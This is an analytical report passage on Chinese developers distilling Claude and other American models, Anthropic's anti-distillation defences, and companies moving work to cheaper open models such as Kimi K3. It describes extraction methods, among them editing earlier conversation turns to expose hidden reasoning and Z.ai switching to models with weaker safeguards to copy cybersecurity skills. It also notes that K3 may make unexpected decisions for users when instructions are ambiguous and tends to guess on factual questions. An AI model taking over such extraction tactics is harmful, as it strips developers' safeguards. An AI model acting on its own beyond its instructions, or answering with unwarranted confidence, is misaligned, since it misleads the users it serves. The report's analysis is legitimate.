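The joint advisory is less careful. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3, and its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Both came out after the period the advisory gives for the copying, and too late to have helped train the original R1 or V3. Most of the other models on the list, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, also came out after R1.

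One possible innocent explanation is that the agencies combined evidence about all the versions DeepSeek released under the same names, including V3.2 in December 2025. In that case, the list of models could be right and the dates wrong.

But evidence about later versions is of little use in judging the R1 that sent Nvidia's shares down in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are on the list, were available in time, but neither is a reasoning model. The OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched, o1, isn't among the 12, although Interconnects recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing its models' reasoning traces around the time of R1's release.

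The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. But at o1's launch price of $60 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would have cost $600,000, adding only about a tenth to that figure. If copying saved DeepSeek a lot of money, it was mainly by sparing it research and experiments, which the price of the tokens doesn't measure.

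### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model, on a large scale. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. The September advisory repeated the accusation, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

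Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, five weeks before K3 came out. Given that timeline, Lambert thinks Fable probably had no impact as a teacher for K3, because he believes most of the work on a model comes after distillation, but it could help later models. Moonshot also had less than five weeks of access, because Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on June 12.

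Moonshot could have made some use of Fable in five weeks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot could have collected examples just as quickly and added some late in K3's training.

However, Anthropic's September report doesn't support the White House's version. It says the campaigns Anthropic identified targeted the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions was by Z.ai. The agencies may know something Anthropic didn't publish. But on the public evidence, Claude Opus likely helped train Moonshot's models, and Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to K3.

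### What the number of exchanges can show

We couldn't determine how much the copier's model improved even from a perfectly accurate count of exchanges, partly because many exchanges never become training examples. Z.ai conducted over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, mostly to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, which is closer to using it for engineering work than to copying it. An agent that takes 20 steps to finish a job uses 20 exchanges, so 151 million exchanges might represent only 7.5 million jobs, many of which the copier would discard as failures or duplicates.

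But distillation doesn't need much data. DeepSeek made its six small models from 800,000 examples. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in areas such as coding and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Alibaba and Moonshot probably had enough material to improve their models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report look more like an experiment, but by July it probably had enough too.

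The NSA, CISA and the FBI infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. That doesn't follow, because a company can put a lot of effort into something that makes only a modest difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already shown how far a model can get without a teacher model. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with Claude's text and one without, and only the Chinese developers could do that.

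### How Anthropic tries to stop copying

Anthropic says it worries about copying partly because the copies lack the original's safeguards. In its experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or cyberattacks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost everything, but Anthropic's account gives few details. If it's right, a developer that wants to stop dangerous abilities from spreading has to prevent the copying of answers about ordinary coding and mathematics, as well as block questions about dangerous subjects.

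*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) describes how Anthropic protects Claude from distillation. The most important measure is limiting access to Claude's reasoning traces. Users see a summary, and the full trace is sent in encrypted form so that Claude can consult it later in the same conversation.

Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 to test how much the full traces help, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%.

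That is a useful difference, but hiding the traces doesn't make copying worthless, because a model that scores 71.8% can still do a lot of programming work. We can't tell the total benefit of distillation from the two scores without knowing how well the student did before it learned from Claude. The summaries taught it almost nothing if it started at 70%, but a great deal if it started at 40%.

Since August 31, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the attached reasoning, because copiers had used such changes to expose hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule now covers every API account on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On these and some other recent models, only the account that generated a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes records that a copier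 has already collected harder to exploit after Anthropic bans the account they came from.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are programs that block requests that look like attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It says they wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for most of the requests it blocks, so failed attempts cost the copier money.

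### How much the defenses have achieved

Anthropic says that these measures have cut the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The company calls this early evidence, and the range is wide, with copiers still getting between 1% and 10% of the tokens they got before.

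Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a copier found a method that the classifiers missed, the measured total would fall even though the copying continued. The figure also counts only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary answers copiers still collect or how many conversations they buy from resellers.

A cut of this size may still leave a determined copier with enough. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by the same proportion, it would still have between 1.5 million and 15 million over three months, while DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples for its small models. The comparison is rough because each long agent job uses many exchanges. But if Alibaba was collecting far more than it could use, Anthropic could block most of the copying and have little effect on the next Qwen model, though a 99% cut would be much more likely to weaken that model than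 a 90% cut.

### Who bears the cost of stopping copiers

According to 许, Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from copiers, who are also paying customers, and given up meaningful revenue. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, a trillion tokens cost about $10 million if there are three input tokens for every output token. This suggests that the lost revenue is in the tens of millions of dollars, which is not much for a company of Anthropic's size.

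The real loss may be even smaller. Anthropic says many of the accounts used stolen cards or stolen access keys, so some of that money would have gone back to the victims. Computing capacity is also scarce, so Anthropic can use what the copiers no longer take up to serve other customers.

The defences also burden honest developers. Many write software that shortens or rearranges long conversations to save money, and some now have to rewrite it. They can drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can make Claude use significantly more tokens. Mistaken blocks are rare, but they affect agents more because each job takes many requests. If the classifiers wrongly blocked one request in a thousand at random, a 20-step job would have about a 2% chance of being interrupted, and the customer would usually pay for the blocked request.

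The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could be worse than blocking for honest users who are mistakenly suspected, because they may not realise that something went wrong and so won't complain. They may instead decide that the model is bad and switch to a cheaper one.

A developer pays the costs of defending its models, while much of the benefit goes to others. If Anthropic stops a Chinese company from copying Claude, OpenAI and Google also face a weaker competitor, and the public may be safer. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is the easier choice for a single company. If one developer protects its models, copiers can turn to another that hasn't.

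Z.ai seems to have done this already. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Fable's safeguards hindered it. According to Anthropic, Z.ai employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Z.ai learned mostly from the other company's model and used Opus mainly to grade answers.

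Better cooperation among American developers would make such switching harder, and both Anthropic and the agencies recommend that companies share information about copiers. But copiers could still download a strong open-weight model and use it as a teacher. Interconnected expects that cutting off American models would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, because China could build its own training-data industry. It also expects the independent developers, which have less data of their own, to suffer most. That second prediction looks less convincing now that Anthropic has traced the largest campaign it has measured to Alibaba.

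## Companies that moved work to open models

Cheap models hurt the leading developers only if customers move work to those models. Several well-known American companies did so in 2026, but most moved routine jobs and kept paying Anthropic or OpenAI for harder ones. Open models therefore have a much larger share of tokens than of spending.

### Lindy and Coinbase

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 employees, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. It relied heavily on Claude until its Anthropic bill exceeded its payroll, and in June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), chief executive Flo Crivello calls DeepSeek "10x cheaper" and says the switch saved millions of dollars. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) puts the cost reduction at about 95% and reports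 that requests succeeded as often as before, though responses were slightly slower.

Lindy had more to gain from switching than most companies, because it sells what the model produces and the model was its largest expense. Few large companies spend more on AI than on staff. Lindy's product also manages email and calendars, which a model some months behind the frontier can probably do well.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its AI spending by nearly half while moving only part of its work to open models. According to 凤凰网, it made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers' routine jobs, such as reviewing code and summarizing documents. Its token use kept growing fast, and it left its engineers' usage limits unchanged because 91% of them had never reached the limit. Changing a default is easy to do and to reverse, and it moves a lot of work because it applies to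 everyone who doesn't pick a model.

### AT&T, Pinterest and Tinder

AT&T is a better test of whether large companies will switch. It had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for customer service, call transcription and coding. Open models handled 20% of its AI use by May 2026 and 40% by early September, according to *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026). In mid-August, Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* put the share at about 25%, so either the company moved a lot of work in a few weeks or these figures don't all measure the same thing. AT&T now processes about 45 billion tokens a day and aims to have 70% of its AI work on open models within a year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026).

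AT&T uses a router, a program that estimates how hard each request is and sends the easier ones to a cheaper model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the company cut its AI bill by 56% and measured a 2% drop in quality. The 56% probably applies to only part of the company's AI use. If AT&T moved 40% of its requests to open models, and those requests had an average cost, the total bill could fall by at most 40%, even if the open models were free.

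This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic and OpenAI earn less from AT&T. According to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*, AT&T aims to keep its employees' spending on the two developers' models flat. Suppose it uses 100 units of AI today, 60 of them from closed models. If its total use doubles and 70% of it runs on open models, it would still buy 60 units from closed developers. If their prices held, their revenue from AT&T would stay the same instead of growing with its AI use.

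Some of AT&T's open models aren't Chinese. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* explains that AT&T built its telecommunications models, OTel 1.0 and 2.0, by training Google's open-weight Gemma 4 further, because general models didn't know enough about the industry. Google, like Claude's developer Anthropic, is near the top of the safety rankings, but when work moves from Claude to Gemma, AT&T has to supply any filters and monitoring itself.

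Companies can also adapt an open model to their own data, which sometimes makes it better than a closed one for a particular job. Pinterest says this is true of the model behind Pinterest Assistant, its shopping and search assistant. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes the company as saying it pays less than 8% of what comparable closed models would cost per transaction. Pinterest has an unusual collection of data and the engineers to use it, so other companies shouldn't expect the same result.

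In January 2026, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year, but its use grew so much that by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. To reduce that spending, it has begun sending some requests from ordinary users to open models, while other work stays on closed ones. It's too early to say how much the change will save.

Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks frontier models such as Claude Fable are already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. That is close to what Christensen called overshoot. If Kuruvila is right, Tinder will have little reason to pay for the next frontier model for most of its work, and it can move each of those tasks to an open model as soon as one matches today's frontier models.

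### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

These three companies' cases are weaker evidence than Lindy's or AT&T's, though the press often names them as adopters of Chinese AI. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 and called it "fast and cheap", according to NPR. But the Lowy Institute counts Qwen as one of 13 models at Airbnb. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) recounts that Airbnb later told CNBC its AI ran mainly on American models and its use of Chinese ones was "limited".

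DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Moonshot's Kimi for what its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, calls "lower-level work" in coding. According to Fortune (2026), Fang told followers that this gave better quality at a lower cost. It's unclear how much DoorDash saved. The phrase "lower-level" implies that the company uses something else for harder work.

Cursor, which sells a tool for programmers, used the Chinese model Kimi to help build its own coding agent, Composer 2, according to Fortune. Unlike the other companies here, Cursor supplies AI to its own customers. When a programmer using Cursor picks Composer 2 over Claude, Anthropic loses work to a product built partly on Kimi, even if the programmer has never considered using a Chinese model.

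Cases like these are a biased sample, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A company that saved millions has more reason to publicize it than one that tried an open model and switched back. But NPR notes that many companies don't like to advertise their use of Chinese models because of the politics.

Some companies have good reasons to stay with Anthropic or OpenAI. Jon Gordner runs Comment.io, a new company building something like Google Docs for programmers and AI agents. He told NPR that saving a few dollars isn't worth it if his team then spends two or three weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. He also said Anthropic's and OpenAI's monthly subscriptions currently provide tokens at a huge discount, and that he would look at open models if the discount ended.

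### OpenRouter's figures and its unusual customers

OpenRouter's records cover far more companies than the news reports do. *State of AI* analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens from the marketplace, mostly from the year to November 2025. Closed models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens, Chinese open models 13% and other open models 13.7%. The open share reached about a third by the end of the period. It rose when developers released strong new open models and mostly held afterwards, which suggests that people were using the models for work as well as trying them out.

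The balance changed much more in 2026. By July, the closed models of the four leading American developers accounted for 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, down from 64% when R1 came out. Their token volume had grown about 39-fold, but that of all other models had grown more than 200-fold.

American companies on OpenRouter moved toward Chinese models, which accounted for 4.5% of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025. That share stayed above 30% every week from February 8, 2026, and reached 46%, according to CNBC. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reported in July that the share was about 58% and had briefly been 63% at the start of the month.

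Worldwide, Chinese models handled 116 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processed in the week of November 2, or 55%. It was the 28th week in a row that they had handled more tokens than American models. These national totals probably cover only the most popular models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. For a week in October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports 172 trillion tokens in all, with about 87 trillion for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. The remaining 66 trillion is far more than Europe's developers are likely to have served.

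A bigger problem is that people who use OpenRouter aren't typical buyers of AI. They go there to compare hundreds of models and switch between them, so they probably care more about price than most buyers do. *State of AI* found that one of the largest uses was creative roleplay, which banks and telephone companies have little use for. More than half of the use came from outside the United States. The data also leaves out use through large companies' contracts with Anthropic and employees' ChatGPT subscriptions.

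OpenRouter's figures also leave out some use of open models. If AT&T runs a downloaded model on its own machines, none of those tokens pass through the marketplace. But the figures probably leave out much more use of closed models, because most companies buy AI directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. The figures are good evidence of what price-conscious developers do when switching is easy, but they don't reliably measure how much of the whole market has moved.

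### Surveys and spending records

Broader evidence shows much less movement to open models. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people who lead AI at American companies and together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. Open models accounted for 4% of the companies' spending on models in 2026, according to 凤凰网. Chinese developers' models made up 89% of that 4%, with Kimi at 61% and DeepSeek at 15%. Chinese open models therefore accounted for about 3.6% of model spending in the same year that they handled more than half of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter.

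The survey probably understates how much work has moved, because open models are cheap and companies that host their own may pay for chips and electricity but not for the model. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which gives it an interest in the result. Still, the bias would have to be very large for the survey to find only 4% if companies were leaving in large numbers.

Companies that chose open models mostly chose an American one in 2025 and a Chinese one a year later. Menlo Ventures' earlier survey (2025) found that Meta's Llama had 9% of companies' AI use and DeepSeek only 1%, half a year after R1 shook the stock market. Those figures measure use and the 2026 ones measure spending, so they don't show whether open models gained or lost share overall.

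*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) also describes slow growth. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, a company that manages other businesses' spending, said business spending on open models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, too slowly to threaten the frontier developers much. Kharazian added that adoption had jumped when a new Chinese model attracted a lot of attention. Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC said open models were among clients' top three topics of conversation, but clients weren't using them "at scale".

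Talk about open models has grown much faster than payments for them. In August and September 2026, companies mentioned open models on calls with investors about six times as often as a year earlier, according to 机器之心. Many of these companies may follow AT&T in moving work to open models in a year or two, or they may be threatening to leave to get a discount, which could reduce OpenAI's revenue even if they move no work.

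### Why buyers paid eight times as much

Even on OpenRouter, buyers were slow to choose the cheaper models. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models received 80% of the tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, according to a January 2026 summary by MIT's Sloan School of Management. They estimated that users worldwide were passing up about $25 billion a year in savings. Björkegren cites their work and a paper by Mert Demirer and colleagues as finding that open models cost 70% to 90% less than closed ones of equal ability.

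Buyers who chose closed models may not have been making a mistake, because a model that performs 90% as well can be worth much less than 90% of the price. Suppose a closed model completes 90% of a company's jobs correctly and an open one completes 81%. A job of 20,000 tokens costs 3.7 cents with the closed model and about half a cent with the open one. The open model therefore saves a little over 3 cents per job but fails on nine more jobs in every hundred. If an employee has to fix each failure, the open model is cheaper only when a fix costs less than about 36 cents, which pays for perhaps half a minute of the employee's time.

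This example fits the companies that moved and the one that stayed. Lindy's requests succeeded as often with DeepSeek as with Claude, so switching didn't add the cost of extra failures. Comment.io, which stayed, expected that switching would require weeks of repairs. The $25 billion estimate applies OpenRouter's prices and its users' habits to the whole market, so it's likely to be too high if many buyers' work is more like Comment.io's.

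Other possible explanations include the cost of switching, ignorance of how good open models have become, and distrust of Chinese developers. Distrust can also count against closed models. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, runs its internal chat system on open-weight models and keeps customer data away from outside frontier models, according to 机器之心. Whatever the reasons were in 2025, some have weakened, and buyers on OpenRouter have since been getting part of the saving from switching to open models.

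Estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price seem to conflict. Tunguz (2025), an investor, concluded from the OpenRouter study that demand responds only weakly to price, so closed developers can still charge a premium for important work. According to Björkegren, Demirer and colleagues found that the shares of open and closed models on one marketplace rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities.

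Both findings can be true. When we compare many models at a single point in time, the expensive ones tend to be better, and people use them despite the price. We can't infer much from that about what happens when a cheap model improves and the expensive one doesn't get cheaper. Demirer's result is more relevant to that question, and it suggests that the price premium lasts only as long as the lead in ability.

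### Token share and spending share

Token shares make the leading developers' losses look larger than they are. If closed models have a share *s* of tokens and cost *r* times as much per token as open ones, their share of spending is

*sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

At Nagle and Yue's prices, *r* is about 8.1. If the four leading American developers' closed models process 23% of tokens, as they did in July 2026, they account for about 71% of spending. Out of every 100 million tokens, the 23 million closed tokens cost $42.78 and the other 77 million cost $17.71.

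That calculation combines 2025 prices with a 2026 token share and treats all the other models as open, though some aren't. Newer prices don't change the result much. Borri and colleagues' OpenRouter figures for April 2026 imply that closed tokens cost about 5.2 times as much as open ones, which lowers the result from 71% to 61%. July figures from Vercel, whose AI Gateway also routes requests among models, imply a ratio of about 6 and a result of 64%.

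| Closed models' share of tokens | Share of spending if they cost 5.2 times as much | 6 times | 8.1 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 50% | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| 23% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| 10% | 37% | 40% | 47% |

Closed developers can lose a lot of tokens at first with little effect on their share of spending. At the 2025 price ratio, falling from 80% of tokens to 50% lowers that share by only 8 points, while falling from 23% to 10% lowers it by 23 points. Their share of spending has held up well so far, but the same loss of tokens will reduce it more from here on.

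Vercel also publishes token and spending shares for the same period. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 36% of Vercel's tokens and 8.6% of spending in July 2026, while Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending. In coding, the largest use, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, and Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

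Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so it misses any discounts. It also counts as open only the models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves. The spending gap between open and closed models could therefore be somewhat smaller than Vercel reports.

Open models' share of spending more than doubled that month, after staying below 4% from April to June while their share of tokens rose from 11% to 29%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for the whole increase, at prices more than eleven times DeepSeek's. The four largest frontier developers' combined share of spending fell to 89%, after at least seven months at 93% or more.

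Google accounted for most of that loss, and the four developers' sales on the gateway still grew. Total spending there rose 37% in July, so their 89% share came to roughly 30% more money than they had received in June. Sales through one fast-growing gateway don't show how the companies did overall. A later section examines their revenue figures.

Open models later gained further on Vercel's gateway, reaching 62% of tokens on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). If their tokens still cost about a sixth as much as the others, open models would account for about 21% of spending. Fairly few customers may be responsible for this use. In June, when open models already had 29% of tokens, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran one in production.

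### How easily companies switch

Customers of Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code, and they often do. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Models added to the gateway in the previous six months handled 81% of July's tokens.

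That last figure is evidence that models had not exceeded these customers' needs. Customers satisfied with an older model would have less reason to keep replacing it, although some of them surely switched to a cheaper one.

Teams also switched in both directions. The average price per token fell by 13.6% in July, entirely because customers changed their mix of models. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and most of these had been paying well above the average. But another quarter paid at least 20% more, and most of these had started on cheap models. The median team's cost fell by only 2.9%. Because switching is easy, Anthropic can win customers from DeepSeek as well as lose them.

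Claude Fable 5's return in July shows how little loyalty users have. After a three-week suspension under US export controls, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Most of the earlier users seem to have found alternatives, while Fable was good enough to attract new ones.

These customers chose a gateway partly because it makes switching easy, so the measured costs of switching are lower than most companies would face. Kulp writes that other companies first have to pick a model, decide where to host it, test it on their own work, perhaps train it further, and check the files for malware. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese open models tend to perform better but wasn't sure the company should offer them to customers.

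Most of this is a one-time expense, so it matters less as the bill grows. Suppose the move takes $400,000 of engineers' time and cuts the bill by 40%. For a company spending $1 million a year, as Tinder expected to in January, the work would pay for itself in a year. At the rate of $10 million a year that Tinder reached in July, it would take about five weeks. If AI spending keeps rising this fast, many companies that had good reason to stay with a closed model in 2026 will have reason to reconsider in 2027.

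Where customers go to save money will depend partly on what the leading developers offer them. OpenAI's customers can already switch to a cheaper OpenAI model. In July, GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the growth in OpenAI's volume on Vercel's gateway, and it costs about a sixth of the gateway's average price per token. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, costs about two thirds of the average, so a customer who wants a much lower bill has to go elsewhere. Anthropic has left the cheapest work to other developers, much as the integrated steel mills left rebar to minimills.

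Kharazian told NPR that he was pessimistic about the Chinese models' prospects in the United States because he expected American developers to respond with lower prices or good open models of their own. Gordner doubted this, because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI might have to charge more as they both prepared to go public.

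## Kimi K3: a cheap entrant moves upmarket

Most of the American companies that adopted open models in 2026 used them only for routine work. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, was good enough to compete for harder work too, but it cost almost four times as much per output token as Moonshot's earlier K2.6. If a cheap developer has to charge nearly as much as the leaders once its model is nearly as good, the leaders' most demanding customers would gain little by switching.

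K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any open-weight model before it. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that each token passes through only 16 of the model's 896 specialized sub-networks. K3 can read text and images, up to a million tokens at once.

### Results at release

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combined nine evaluations. Only Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) scored higher. K3 did especially well at agent work, placing first in a test of automating tasks in business software and second, behind Fable, in a test of long office projects that end in a spreadsheet or presentation. In blind comparisons by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3's web page designs to those of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with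 frontier-level results* (2026).

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable. Two thirds of the benchmarks covered vision and agent work, and the list included no serious mathematics tests and nothing on cybersecurity or biology. In one coding test, Fable's safeguards sent 35% of the tasks to a fallback model, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable's score. Customers whose work triggers the safeguards would also be sent to the fallback model, so the safeguards can reduce Anthropic's sales as well as its benchmark scores.

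K3's weaknesses were mostly in areas that Moonshot's list left out. On the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. It also tended to guess on factual questions. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 51% wrongly instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for K2.6. But K3 got 46% of all the questions right, compared with 33% for K2.6, so wrong answers rose only from about 26 per 100 questions to about 28.

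Moonshot warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and that it was noticeably worse to use than Fable or Sol.

### What happened to the price advantage

R1's tokens cost about one twenty-seventh as much as those of the competing OpenAI model. K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but most of that saving disappeared in use. The table combines figures from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* and Artificial Analysis, all from July 2026. Prices are per million tokens, and speed is in output tokens per second.

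| Model | Input / output price | Speed | Cost to run the whole index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 / $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 / $25.00 | 58 | $3,753 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 / $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | 177 | $712 | $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 / $6.00 | 52 | $640 | $0.31 |

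K3 was 29% cheaper than Sol for the whole set of tests but only 10% cheaper per task. The two figures differ because the cost per task is an average that gives some tests more weight than others. On either measure, K3's cost advantage over Sol was much smaller than R1's over o1. K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the tests, roughly twice the median for other models, and was the slowest of the six.

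K3 could be the more expensive choice on long jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it cost $10.57 per task on the office projects, more than Opus 4.8 and about ten times as much as K2.6. Each project took K3 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as Fable took. K3 wrote about 120,000 tokens per project, which cost only $1.80, so most of the cost must have come from reading. K3 averaged 83 steps per project, compared with 67 for Fable and 50 for Sol, and an agent usually rereads its record of the job at each step.

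The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* overstated the change when it called K3's price a sign that super-cheap Chinese AI was ending, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro still cost 4 cents per task. But V4 Pro scored 44 on the index, 13 points below K3, so buyers had to choose between a very cheap model and one close to the frontier, like K3. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest, was about 90% cheaper.

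We can't infer K3's running costs from its price. Moonshot may have charged more because customers would pay it, in which case it had room to cut prices later. But the model's size suggests that at least part of the increase reflected higher costs. If so, Moonshot lacked an extendable core, meaning a cost advantage it could keep as it moved upmarket, as steel minimills did.

American closed models were also getting cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (21 cents per task) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (26 cents) matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 at a lower cost. Grok 4.5 scored 54 for 31 cents. A company looking for a cheaper alternative to Claude in July therefore did not need a Chinese or open model. It might still have switched to a less safety-focused developer, since Meta and xAI, which makes Grok, both scored well below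 Anthropic on the AI Safety Index.

### Losses at other Chinese developers

Between the market close on July 15 and that on July 17, the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, the same as after R1. But Nvidia fell only 4.6%, compared with 17.0% in January 2025. Two Chinese AI developers had the largest losses Taboga reports. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and its GLM models, fell 35.1%, and MiniMax fell 17.1%. Futures tied to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic 1.8%.

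Taboga's explanation is that R1 was news about how many chips AI needs, while K3 was news about how many companies can supply a near-frontier model. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it. MiniMax had the only open model that accepted both images and video, and K3 was strong at visual work. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had much else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent also publish open models, but they have large businesses in cloud computing, shopping or games, and their shares fell by only about 1%. Shares in Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, rose 3.9%.

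This makes sense if cheap entrants are each other's closest substitutes. A company that has already accepted the inconvenience of running GLM-5.2 can replace it with K3 fairly easily, while a company that uses Claude Code would give up more by switching. It also fits what happened in steel, where minimills' profits fell once they competed mainly with each other.

The figures are hard to interpret because companies were also reporting earnings, investors were already reassessing semiconductor stocks, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. These events don't easily explain why Zhipu fell more than twenty times as far as the S&P 500, but they could explain the smaller movements, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Futures on those two companies trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders can move the price, so the difference between 5.0% and 1.8% is weak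 evidence of which company K3 threatened more.

### Too few chips for new customers

Within days of the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them. It hadn't yet released the weights, so no other company could offer the model to the customers it turned away. The shortage of chips briefly protected Moonshot's competitors, even though its model was in demand and cost less than Fable.

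Moonshot published the weights later that month, along with some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Other companies could then supply the missing capacity, but only if they had a lot of hardware. K3 stores its weights in about 4 bits each, so the weights alone need roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips. An ordinary company has far less hardware than that, so most buyers have to rent K3 from a specialist, which also needs to make a profit.

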